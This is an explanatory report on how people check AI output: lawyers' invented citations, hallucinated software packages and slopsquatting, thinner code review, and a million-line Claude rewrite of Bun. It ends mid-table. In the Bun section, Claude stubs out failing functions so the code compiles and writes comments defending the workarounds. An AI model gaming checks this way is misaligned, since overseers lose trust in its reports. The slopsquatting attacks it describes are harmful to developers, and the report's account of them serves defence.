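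Attention better explains the cases where somebody did check. Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review missed the errors in *Prince Global*, and a junior lawyer and a paralegal were assigned to check the brief in *Leiske*. Schwartz is a good example of automation bias, because he searched for *Varghese*, found nothing and still preferred ChatGPT's version. Poulton made a similar mistake, but she trusted a colleague and didn't know that a machine was involved, so automation bias in the strict sense explains Lawyer A's behavior better than hers.

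The Dove Cay filing fits neither explanation especially well. The lead lawyer's lookup correctly confirmed that the case existed, but the firm may not have realized that a quotation attributed to a real case could be invented.

The two explanations also overlap. Skitka's definition of a commission error includes following a machine's instruction without verifying it, so "he didn't check" may describe automation bias as well as laziness. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the same lawyer would have checked a human's draft, and court records rarely contain that information. Lawyers relied on each other's unchecked research long before ChatGPT, but careless colleagues rarely invented cases, so the same negligence did less damage.

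Sanctions opinions probably overstate how many of the errors that get past review are due to negligence. A lawyer who checked carefully and missed one wrong page number is less likely to face a sanctions hearing, and a misstatement that nobody notices never leads to an opinion. Negligence best explains the flagrant cases with invented decisions, but limited attention probably accounts for more of the false quotations and misrepresented cases that get past people who do check.

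### Whether junior lawyers will learn to catch the errors

Judge Subramanian sanctioned nobody in *Hill v. Foundation Media* (unrelated to *Hill v. Workday*), but he used the case to raise a longer-term worry. According to Duane Morris, a plaintiff without a lawyer had sued over copyright and lost on September 22, 2026. Two days later, Subramanian ordered the winning side's lead lawyer to declare whether anyone had used AI on a response brief, and whether unchecked AI use had produced certain quotations and a citation.

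On September 29, he called the episode a "wakeup call". He told the lead lawyer to confirm that somebody had double-checked every citation, quotation and legal claim when using AI. He also warned clients against demanding AI-assisted briefs just to save money, and said that relying too heavily on AI could stunt young lawyers' development.

Duane Morris warns that law firms depend on experienced lawyers to catch a model's errors, but lawyers gain that experience partly through the research and drafting that the model now does. The firm suggests that, at least for important work, a lawyer frame the issue and choose the authorities before AI produces any text. This matters less for routine work that someone can check mechanically.

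The medical studies support half of the argument, that experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions from AI. Experienced radiologists resisted them better than beginners did, and residents with more training showed less automation bias. But the studies compared people who already had different amounts of experience, not trainees who learned with AI and trainees who learned without it, so they can't show whether using AI slows the growth of that skill. Judge Subramanian expressed an informed concern about this but made no findings on it.

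A generation of poorly trained lawyers would do the most harm on checks that take legal judgment, such as deciding whether a case supports the argument. A first-year lawyer or a paralegal can still look up a case and search it for a quotation.

Experience is not enough by itself, either. Poulton knew enough insolvency law to doubt the invented rule, and she approved the letter anyway.

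## Software packages that do not exist

Poulton's doubts were one of the last safeguards at Pinsent Masons, because nothing would have stopped the letter automatically. In programming, the closest equivalent of an invented case is a package hallucination, in which a model recommends a software library that nobody has published. The computer usually can't find the library and stops with an error, even if no person notices the mistake.

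### Packages, registries and install commands

A package is a bundle of code that somebody published for others to reuse, for example to extract tables from PDF files. Python programmers get most of their packages from PyPI, a public registry, and JavaScript programmers get theirs from npm. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, points out that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and that neither reviews first-time uploads.

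To install a package, a programmer types a command such as `pip install tabula-py`. The installer looks up that exact name in the registry, then downloads the package and any others it depends on. Installing a package can also run code from it, so the programmer is trusting whoever published it.

The program then loads the package with an import line, which may use a different name. For example, code that uses tabula-py begins with `import tabula`. This mismatch causes trouble for programmers and for researchers counting invented packages.

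### How a model arrives at a false name

Package names follow loose patterns, and a model that has learned these patterns can produce a name that fits them but that no package has. According to Aikido, a security company, a model combined the names of two real JavaScript packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift", which didn't exist.

Churilov suggests two other causes. Tutorials sometimes call a package by its import name or a nickname, and models from different companies learn from the same tutorials. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has components with names like `@ember/service`, which look like separate packages but are only available as part of Ember's main package.

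In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested some simpler explanations for the invented names. Only 0.17% of the invented Python names belonged to packages that had since disappeared from PyPI, though the researchers had expected many more. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real Python package's name, so most were not spelling mistakes. The researchers concluded that the underlying cause was still an open question.

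### How often models did this in 2024

In a study presented at USENIX Security in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. About half of the tasks were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from any install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list of January 10, 2024.

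The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were invented. There were 205,474 different invented names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%, while the open models, which anyone can download, averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate for Python, 3.59%. CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, invented almost 36% of the JavaScript packages it named.

These figures overstate how often a programmer would have seen a false install command. Such commands appeared in only about 7% of the output, and most of the names came from the researchers' follow-up questions.

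Using four models, the researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented Python package, ten times each. The same invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. A programmer who asks again may therefore get the same false name and could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

When asked directly whether a package existed, three of the four models answered correctly more than 75% of the time. Checking the registry is much more reliable, and the installer does that anyway.

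### Rates in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same tasks to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, invented 4.8%, so it had caught up with the commercial models. The best model was no better than GPT-4 Turbo had been two years earlier. The comparison with the earlier results is rough because Churilov took package names from install commands and import lines, without asking the models follow-up questions.

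Churilov's first published rates were too high. He had counted some correct imports as invented packages because the import name differed from the package name, and his registry lists were out of date. Fixing these and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop. The rate would have been 32.3% if it had included modules that come with Python.

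Many programmers now use coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and run commands. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) tested three of them, Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands. With ordinary instructions, they tried to install invented packages at rates below 3.5%. Agents also have few occasions to add new packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests written by agents added one to a project. An agent that gets an error can also try another package name before a person sees the code.

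### When somebody registers the invented name

In *npx Confusion*, Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen describes following a database tool's documentation and getting a "404 Not Found" error from npm because a package didn't exist. If a stranger had registered the name, Eriksen would have seen the usual prompt asking whether to proceed, and he admits that he would have agreed. The false name came from the tool's documentation, so the danger doesn't depend on language models.

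Models make the problem worse by generating the same nonexistent package names repeatedly. A name generated only once is of little use to an attacker, but if many people receive the same name, an attacker can publish a harmful package under it. The next person who follows the model's suggestion will install that package without an error. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Churilov found 104 nonexistent names that all five of the models he tested generated, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' models.

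Researchers have shown that people and agents do install packages whose names AI models invented. According to DZone, security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept inventing. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the Chinese company Alibaba copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

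*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* recounts that when Eriksen registered the package name react-codeshift on January 14, 2026, 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub already referred to it. His empty package soon had downloads. The name had first appeared in 47 model-written instruction files for coding agents, which people copied and translated into Japanese without checking whether the package existed. Text that people copy without running gets no automatic check, so the name spread much like the false citations that Dec's lawyer said she had probably copied from an old brief.

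Some cases involved harmful code. Xygeni, which sells security software, describes a malicious package called "unused-imports", a name that models gave in place of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. People kept installing it even after npm flagged it. *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, a Czech article on Root.cz, reports that the security firm Koi linked the package names in PhantomRaven, a large campaign exposed in October 2025, to slopsquatting.

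The link to AI hallucinations is less certain in other attacks. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages with plausible names within 48 hours. A plausible name is weak evidence that a model suggested it, since attackers were imitating real package names long before ChatGPT.

In the best estimate of how often this happens, Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, but he didn't inspect the code in most of the others. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before he ran his tests. Churilov had mistakenly made his list of shared invented names public for six months. People did not register those names more often than the ones he had kept private, though his sample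 was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

### An invented package and an invented case, step by step

| Step | Invented package | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the name | It fits the usual pattern | It fits the usual citation format |
| Someone reads the draft | Nothing looks wrong | Nothing looks wrong |
| Someone uses the draft | The installer can't find the package and stops | The lawyer files the brief without any error |
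| Someone discovers the problem | The programmer, usually within minutes | An opponent or a judge, perhaps weeks later, or nobody |
| Someone pays for it | The programmer corrects a line | The lawyer may face sanctions, and the client may lose the motion |
| A stranger makes the name real | Anyone can register it | Nobody outside the courts can issue the decision |

An invented package name and an invented case citation are equally hard to spot by reading. They differ at the third step, because a program has to fetch a package to use it, but a lawyer can cite a case that nobody has opened.

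The installer looks up every package name every time, so a programmer rushing to meet a deadline can't skip the check. If the package doesn't exist, installation fails automatically, even if the programmer suspects nothing and doesn't know that a model wrote the code.

A crash also shows the error to the person who can fix it most easily. TrendAI, another security company, describes an agent that invented a package. Moments later, the build (the process that assembles a program) crashed with the message "module not found". Nobody outside the team needs to learn of such a mistake. In *Mata*, by contrast, opposing lawyers raised the problem, which gave Schwartz and LoDuca a reason to hide it.

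Invented packages seldom go undetected, at least while their names remain unregistered, so a model that invented packages and cases at the same rate could still cause far more trouble in court than in software.

However, the "Module not found" error also appears when a real package isn't installed yet, so a programmer may ask the model what to install and get the same invented name again. If the import line is in a part of the program that rarely runs, and no test covers it, the error may first appear in production.

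### Packages that install without an error

A successful installation shows only that a package with that name exists. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of model inventions, and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula. Someone who runs `pip install tabula` to extract tables from PDFs gets an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. The installation succeeds, but the program will probably fail later, when it tries to open a PDF with that tool.

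False package names that match existing packages may be common. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the false names that small local models produced already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Spracklen and colleagues counted a name as invented only if no package used it, so their method would have missed these, and they acknowledge that their rates are therefore a lower bound.

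An AI agent can also choose the right package but an unsafe version of it, much as a lawyer can accurately cite a decision that a later court has overruled. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar et al., 2026) examined 117,062 package changes in pull requests. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known security flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was already available for about 87% of the agents' unsafe choices.

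The agents and the people may have been working on different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that agents are worse at choosing versions. The flawed versions would generally have installed normally, and tests of what a program does can pass despite the flaw. The fix required moving to a new major version in 37% of the agents' cases, compared with 13% of the people's. This may be because models reproduce old versions from their training data, though the study didn't test that.

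Malicious packages can work normally for a while. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) describes two packages that posed as spellcheckers and had just over 1,000 downloads between them. The first three versions of one package contained harmful code but did not run it, and a later version did. A programmer who tried an early version would have seen no error.

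A popular package can be unsafe even when its name is correct. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* reports that on August 28, 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of an npm package with about 671,000 downloads a month. A model that recommended the package that day would have given the right name, and the installer would have found it. Teams can reduce these risks with lists of approved packages and versions, but someone has to decide what goes on the lists and keep them current.

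## Code review when AI writes more than people can read

An installer catches a missing package because it has to look up the name. Most coding mistakes don't trigger a lookup, so software teams rely on tests and on a second programmer who reads the pull request. Code can be written much faster with AI, but the second programmer still reads at the same speed.

### What a reader can see in a change

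*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research, including a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, for the view that code review both finds defects and spreads knowledge of the code through a team. It also cites a 2015 paper titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*. Review could be worth a team's time for the knowledge it spreads, even if it misses many errors.

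Some errors are hard to see because the evidence lies outside the changed lines. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) describes one from librealsense, an Intel software project. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, replaced a number in a performance test with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined the constant. The error stayed in the project for more than three weeks. Giving a number a name is usually an improvement, so the new line looked better than the old one. A reviewer would have had to search for the definition to notice that it didn't exist, much as a lawyer would have to open a case to notice that a plausible quotation from it is false.

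Large changes are harder to review. A reviewer with half an hour can spend 36 seconds on each line of a 50-line change, but less than four seconds on each line of a 500-line change. Lines can also conflict with one another, and the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the change itself. The small change has 1,225 pairs of lines and the large one has 124,750, although no reviewer checks every pair.

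This is only a calculation, and reviewers may adjust in practice. He and colleagues note that reviewers give larger changes more attention. But to read the code as thoroughly, reviewers would have to increase their attention at least as fast as the code grows, which seems unlikely on a busy team. Large changes may also wait longer. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that pull requests from the coding agent Claude Code had a median of 495 changed lines and waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review. Those from four other agents were much smaller and waited between one and four hours.

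### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. He et al., who agreed not to name the company, studied 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

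In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Some of the increase came from changes that affected everyone, so the researchers' main estimate of AI's effect on an individual developer's pull requests is lower, at 1.46 times. Developers also chose when to start using AI, which may have biased that estimate. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

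The effect on review is easier to see:

| Measure | Before the goal | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. On these figures, about nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review.

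The missing comments were probably a sign of less careful reading rather than better code, because pull requests were getting larger as reviewers ran out of time. An individual approval without a comment can still follow a careful reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to write.

When people did review AI-authored pull requests, they took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge than they did for others, controlling for the author, the month and the size of the change. Reviewers also wrote about 9% more comments but did not ask for more rounds of revision. They may have needed more explanation of code that its nominal author hadn't written, though the study can't confirm this.

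Changes that got a human comment had not returned to their earlier speed by 2026. Before the boom, the slowest tenth of these changes took about 63 hours or more from the first saved change to the end of review. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank in 2026 largely because it sent fewer changes through this kind of review.

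### Why more code brings few extra releases

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before customers have a product they can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's extra output survives these later steps. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier.

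Developers who adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents) wrote an estimated 17.3 times as many lines of code. They opened 2.5 times as many pull requests but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as review. How much the extra code helps depends on how easily it can replace that work. On their scale, zero means that it can't replace any, and their estimate is 0.25. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights gives a sense of what this means:

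> output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the estimate of 0.25. If code and human work both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by 17.3 raises output by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

Human work in this model includes everything people do after the code exists, so the estimate doesn't isolate review. Demirer and colleagues could not measure software quality directly. In four large app stores, they found more new apps but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

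The company with the doubling goal got closer to its target than one might expect from this model, partly because it counted merged changes rather than releases. Its people also did less work on each change, which eased the shortage of human work.

### Two ways to read a flat revert rate

To see whether the company had merged more bad code, he and colleagues looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, usually because something broke. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than before. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%. The researchers call this essentially flat, although it means that the share that failed to merge rose by about two-thirds.

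The hopeful interpretation is that quality held up. If thinner review had let many more serious bugs through, programmers should have had to undo more of the work. They didn't seem to spend unusual effort repairing it either. In the week after an AI-authored change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely than after other changes to open a bug fix in the same project. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these developers were probably just busier.

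Kraishan found similar results in public projects. The study compared 33,596 pull requests from five AI agents with 4,027 by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025, and counted reverts within 90 days of a merge. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people. People may have given Codex easier tasks. The study identified reverts from the messages on later changes to the same file, so some of the reverts it counted may have undone a different change.

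On a sceptical interpretation, reverts are a poor measure of quality. Programmers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. A password left in the code may cause no visible trouble for years. If other code already depends on a faulty change, programmers will usually patch it rather than revert it.

Reverts can also become a smaller share of pull requests while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before, 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. It isn't clear whether those fixes repaired old code or new code, and AI tools may simply label fixes more consistently than people do.

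The flat revert rate is decent evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, since programmers would have had to undo many broken changes. It is weak evidence about defects that take months to surface. Careful reading is one of the few ways to find those defects early, and the company was doing less of it per change. He and colleagues also conclude that they can't rule out harm to quality.

### Weaknesses in code that people merged

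Researchers can also inspect merged code for problems that never led to a revert. Finding a fair comparison is hard because people write insecure code too.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues used software to compare the code in public projects before and after 302,600 AI-authored changes, and found 484,366 problems that the changes had introduced. About 89% were "code smells", features such as needless complexity that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Between 7.5% and 14.8% of changes introduced at least one problem, depending on the AI assistant. Of the problems that the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. These figures cover only AI-authored changes, so they don't show whether people would have done better.

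Kraishan compared agents' pull requests with people's, and the agents did better. A text search found patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the code, in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of those by people. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were several times larger than the others, so they had more room for such patterns. A search like this can flag harmless code and miss flaws that depend on context. An early version of one search matched ordinary import lines, which inflated the count for its category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

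*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines changes that AI agents wrote to improve security. The agents often repeated the same few weaknesses, including injection flaws, where an attacker's input runs as a command. Reviewers merged many of these changes anyway and rejected others over minor issues. This is stronger evidence that review misses weaknesses, because reviewers of security changes have good reason to look for them.

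These studies don't show that AI writes worse code than people, at least in popular public projects. But a team that merges three times as much code with the same rate of flaws gets three times as many flaws, and has less time per change to find them.

### The Amazon outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app had outages that lasted almost six hours. Customers could not buy anything or see prices, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. The official cause was a faulty software update.

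Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, wrote to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently", according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Rogelberg (2026) reports in Fortune that Amazon held a mandatory meeting on March 10 about the outages.

A briefing note for the meeting, obtained by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected a large part of the system. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the factors also included new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Under a new rule, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval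 for any AI-assisted change.

Amazon disputed that AI-written code was to blame. ThreatCluster's *Amazon Faces Outages Linked to AI-Generated Code Changes* (2026), a summary of news reports, reports that the company attributed the incidents to user error and misconfigured access controls. According to the software company Tessl, Amazon had also described two December 2025 outages at its cloud business, AWS, as "user error, not AI error" and treated the involvement of AI tools as a coincidence. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* adds that Amazon called the December outages "extremely limited". One affected a single service in parts of mainland China, and the other apparently had no effect visible to AWS customers.

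The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If an engineer accepts a bad change from an AI tool, or gives the tool more access than it needs, the result is both a user error and an AI-assisted failure. Most of the coverage relies on the same Financial Times reporting, so repetition by other outlets doesn't make the story more certain. The reports support a link between AI-assisted changes and some of the outages, but they can't show which check failed because they omit who reviewed the faulty update, which tests it passed and how much of it a model wrote.

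The new rule makes a named, experienced person responsible, which may discourage careless changes but could also overload that person. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where about 90% of pull requests had the AI label by the end, a rule like this would probably have sent most of the junior engineers' work to their senior colleagues. PC Gamer, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, and Tessl notes that engineers were among the most affected groups.

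The reports also don't describe what the senior engineer has to check. Running the change and tracing its effects might prevent the next outage, but the engineer could also just skim it because a colleague seems competent, as the partner at Pinsent Masons did with the invented insolvency rule.

### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

Tests can ease the burden on reviewers because a computer can run thousands of them, but they help much less when the same model writes both the code and the tests.

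Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders over $50 and otherwise charges $5. A model misreads the rule as "$50 or more" and writes this:

```python
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5

def test_shipping():
    assert shipping(50) == 0
```

The test passes, although a customer who spends exactly $50 should pay for shipping. More tests based on the same misreading would also pass. A person who wrote the test from the shop's rule, without looking at the code, would have expected $5 and caught the mistake. A passing test can make matters worse, because a hurried reviewer may take it as proof that somebody checked the rule.

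A model can also write a test that records the code's current output as the expected answer. Such a test is useful for detecting later changes in behavior, but it can't show that the original behavior was correct.

Even independent tests check only part of what a project's maintainers, the programmers responsible for it, care about. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that many bug fixes written by agents introduced duplicated text values or hard-to-follow logic. Such code can pass every test, but a maintainer might still reject it because the next person who changes one copy of a duplicated value may forget the others. In that study, neither quick merging nor a high acceptance rate reliably indicated better code, so a merge doesn't prove that a maintainer looked closely.

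### A million lines in 11 days

The best argument against reading every line comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves memory management to the programmer, in Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and Sumner merged the result on May 14, 2026, after 11 days.

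Sumner discloses that he has an interest in the project's success. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and he used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work. Most of the details come from his own post.

The change added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line per second would take 280 hours, longer than the 11 days. Sumner read many of the lines himself, comparing the old and new versions side by side, but he mostly relied on other checks.

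The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. It is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig version. On Linux, it makes almost 1.4 million comparisons. Claude had to match answers set before the rewrite began. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and before merging he confirmed that the tests were running.

Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another library and then freed it while the library was still using it. The library would later have freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error. Sumner also watched the whole process, and when he saw a recurring mistake, he usually changed the instructions instead of fixing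 the code by hand.

Claude made one such mistake when Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile. It began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which let the code compile without fixing the errors, and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he says the problem stopped within hours.

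By July 8, people had found 19 features that worked in the old version but broke in the new one despite the checks. The team has fixed all of them. Several broke because lines that looked the same in both languages behaved differently. In the Zig version, for example, an instruction inside an `assert` check always ran. Rust leaves the equivalent `debug_assert!` out of the finished product, along with any instruction inside it, so the feature worked in the programmers' test builds and failed for users. Someone comparing the two versions line by line could easily have approved the Rust code.

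Another error should have been easier to spot. Claude had set a storage limit to a temporary value, and the comment beside it called the number a "stand-in". This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit. According to Sumner, two AI reviewers checked every line, so both evidently let this error through. They were copies of the model that wrote the code, and reviewing it in separate conversations doesn't remove blind spots that come from shared training.

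Nineteen is low for a million lines, but it includes only what people had noticed less than two months after the merge. The new version was still a public preview then, though it was already in serious use. Sumner writes that Claude Code had run on it since June 17 and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the unreleased Bun's version number in it. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes.

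The Bun rewrite shows that a team can responsibly merge code that no person has fully read if it has a better way to check the code than reading it. Bun had an old program that defined the correct behavior, a large set of tests that the model hadn't written, an engineer who knew the code well, and about $165,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's public prices. Most new software has no earlier version to match, so somebody first has to decide what the program should do. If that decision is also left to the model, the tests it writes can pass without anyone noticing that the program does the wrong thing.

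## Why court cases about false citations keep increasing

Public counts of false citations have grown quickly since *Mata*, but they include only those that a court noticed and wrote about. A false citation that nobody looks up causes no visible trouble. By contrast, when the Bun rewrite broke a feature, somebody eventually noticed, so Sumner could count the failures.

### What the best-known count includes

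Most published figures come from Damien Charlotin's database, which lists decisions by courts and tribunals, not the filings themselves. Charlotin includes a decision if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that somebody relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. As an exception, he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, which he describes as a judgment call.

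A brief may produce one entry whether it contains one fake case or fourteen. If the author withdraws the brief before the judge comments on it, there is no entry.

Many entries record something milder than a punishment. The early-May copy of Charlotin's database has nine decisions dated April 30, 2026, all from US federal trial courts. Six involved people without lawyers. Four of the nine were warnings, four were orders to explain what had happened, and one imposed a $1,500 penalty on a New York lawyer who had said viruses and other malware on his computer were to blame.

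### How fast the count is growing

The database had about 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 in early May 2026 and 2,203 in October, when Demir reported the total.

The database roughly tripled in under a year, but some of the growth came from adding older decisions. Of the 2,203 entries, 1,264 date from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. The database held only 712 entries in late December, so more than 200 of the older decisions must have been added after that. Comparing decisions by the date they were issued is therefore safer than comparing database totals. Even if all 939 earlier decisions came from 2025, they would average 78 a month, compared with roughly 130 a month in 2026.

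The monthly pace may have peaked, though. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research that found the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of this decline may disappear as researchers find more decisions, especially from the third quarter, which ended less than a month before the article appeared. Judges may also now be less inclined to write about a problem they see often.

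Still, the fall is a good reason not to assume the earlier trend will continue. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, and reports a projection of 1,200 to 1,300 by the end of the year if the pace continues. On the present evidence, courts wrote many more of these decisions in 2026 than in 2025, but fewer per month as the year went on.

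### Who files false citations

Most US entries involve pro se litigants, people who appear in court without a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and counted 885 US entries for pro se litigants and 587 for lawyers. The pro se share was about 59%, much the same as a year earlier. These litigants often can't pay for a legal database, and many don't know that a model can invent a case.

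Because people who represent themselves also file false citations, the legal profession is limited in how far it can reduce the total number of cases. A bar association can't suspend them, and a law firm's AI policy doesn't apply to them. Courts can still punish them. In June 2023, eight days before the *Mata* decision, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint over invented citations and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's fees and costs.

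In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the size of each lawyer's firm in 114 US cases from the database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Some cases involved several firms, so she counted 129 firms.

| Size of firm | Number in the sample |
|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 |
| 101 to 1,000 lawyers | 5 |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 |
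| Government office | 2 |

About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Whether this means small firms are more careless depends on how much of the court work they do. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices.

If small firms account for 90% of the incidents and file 75% of all briefs by lawyers, their rate per brief is three times that of other lawyers. If they file 90% of the briefs, the rates are the same. Comparing the rates therefore requires small firms' share of briefs. Their share of lawyers is only a rough substitute, because many lawyers at large firms work on contracts and mergers and rarely file anything in court.

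Plaintiffs' false citations may also be more likely to get caught. In 56% of Pfefferkorn's cases the false citations came from the plaintiff's side, and in 31% from the defendant's. If defendants more often have lawyers with the time and subscriptions to check an opponent's citations, plaintiffs' errors will be over-represented.

There is good reason to expect a higher rate at small firms, which have fewer people to check citations and often a cheaper research subscription, like the one that gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases. Pfefferkorn's data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Her sample also ends before the errors at Sullivan & Cromwell and Richards, Layton & Finger, which had far more staff to catch them.

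### Whether better models will solve the problem

Many people expected these cases to become less common as models improved. That would require models to keep inventing fewer citations, the people who file briefs to use the improved models, and the error rate to fall faster than the number of AI-written citations grows.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the error rate keeps falling. They gave eight ChatGPT models, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 prompts asking for documents like those that had got people into trouble in court. Each model had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up all of them on CourtListener and Westlaw.

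They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the cited location. They didn't count false quotations or real cases cited for the wrong point, so the true error rates must be higher.

The table also applies these rates to a document with 11 citations, about the average in the experiment, assuming each citation is false independently of the others.

| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in 11 |
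|---|---|---|
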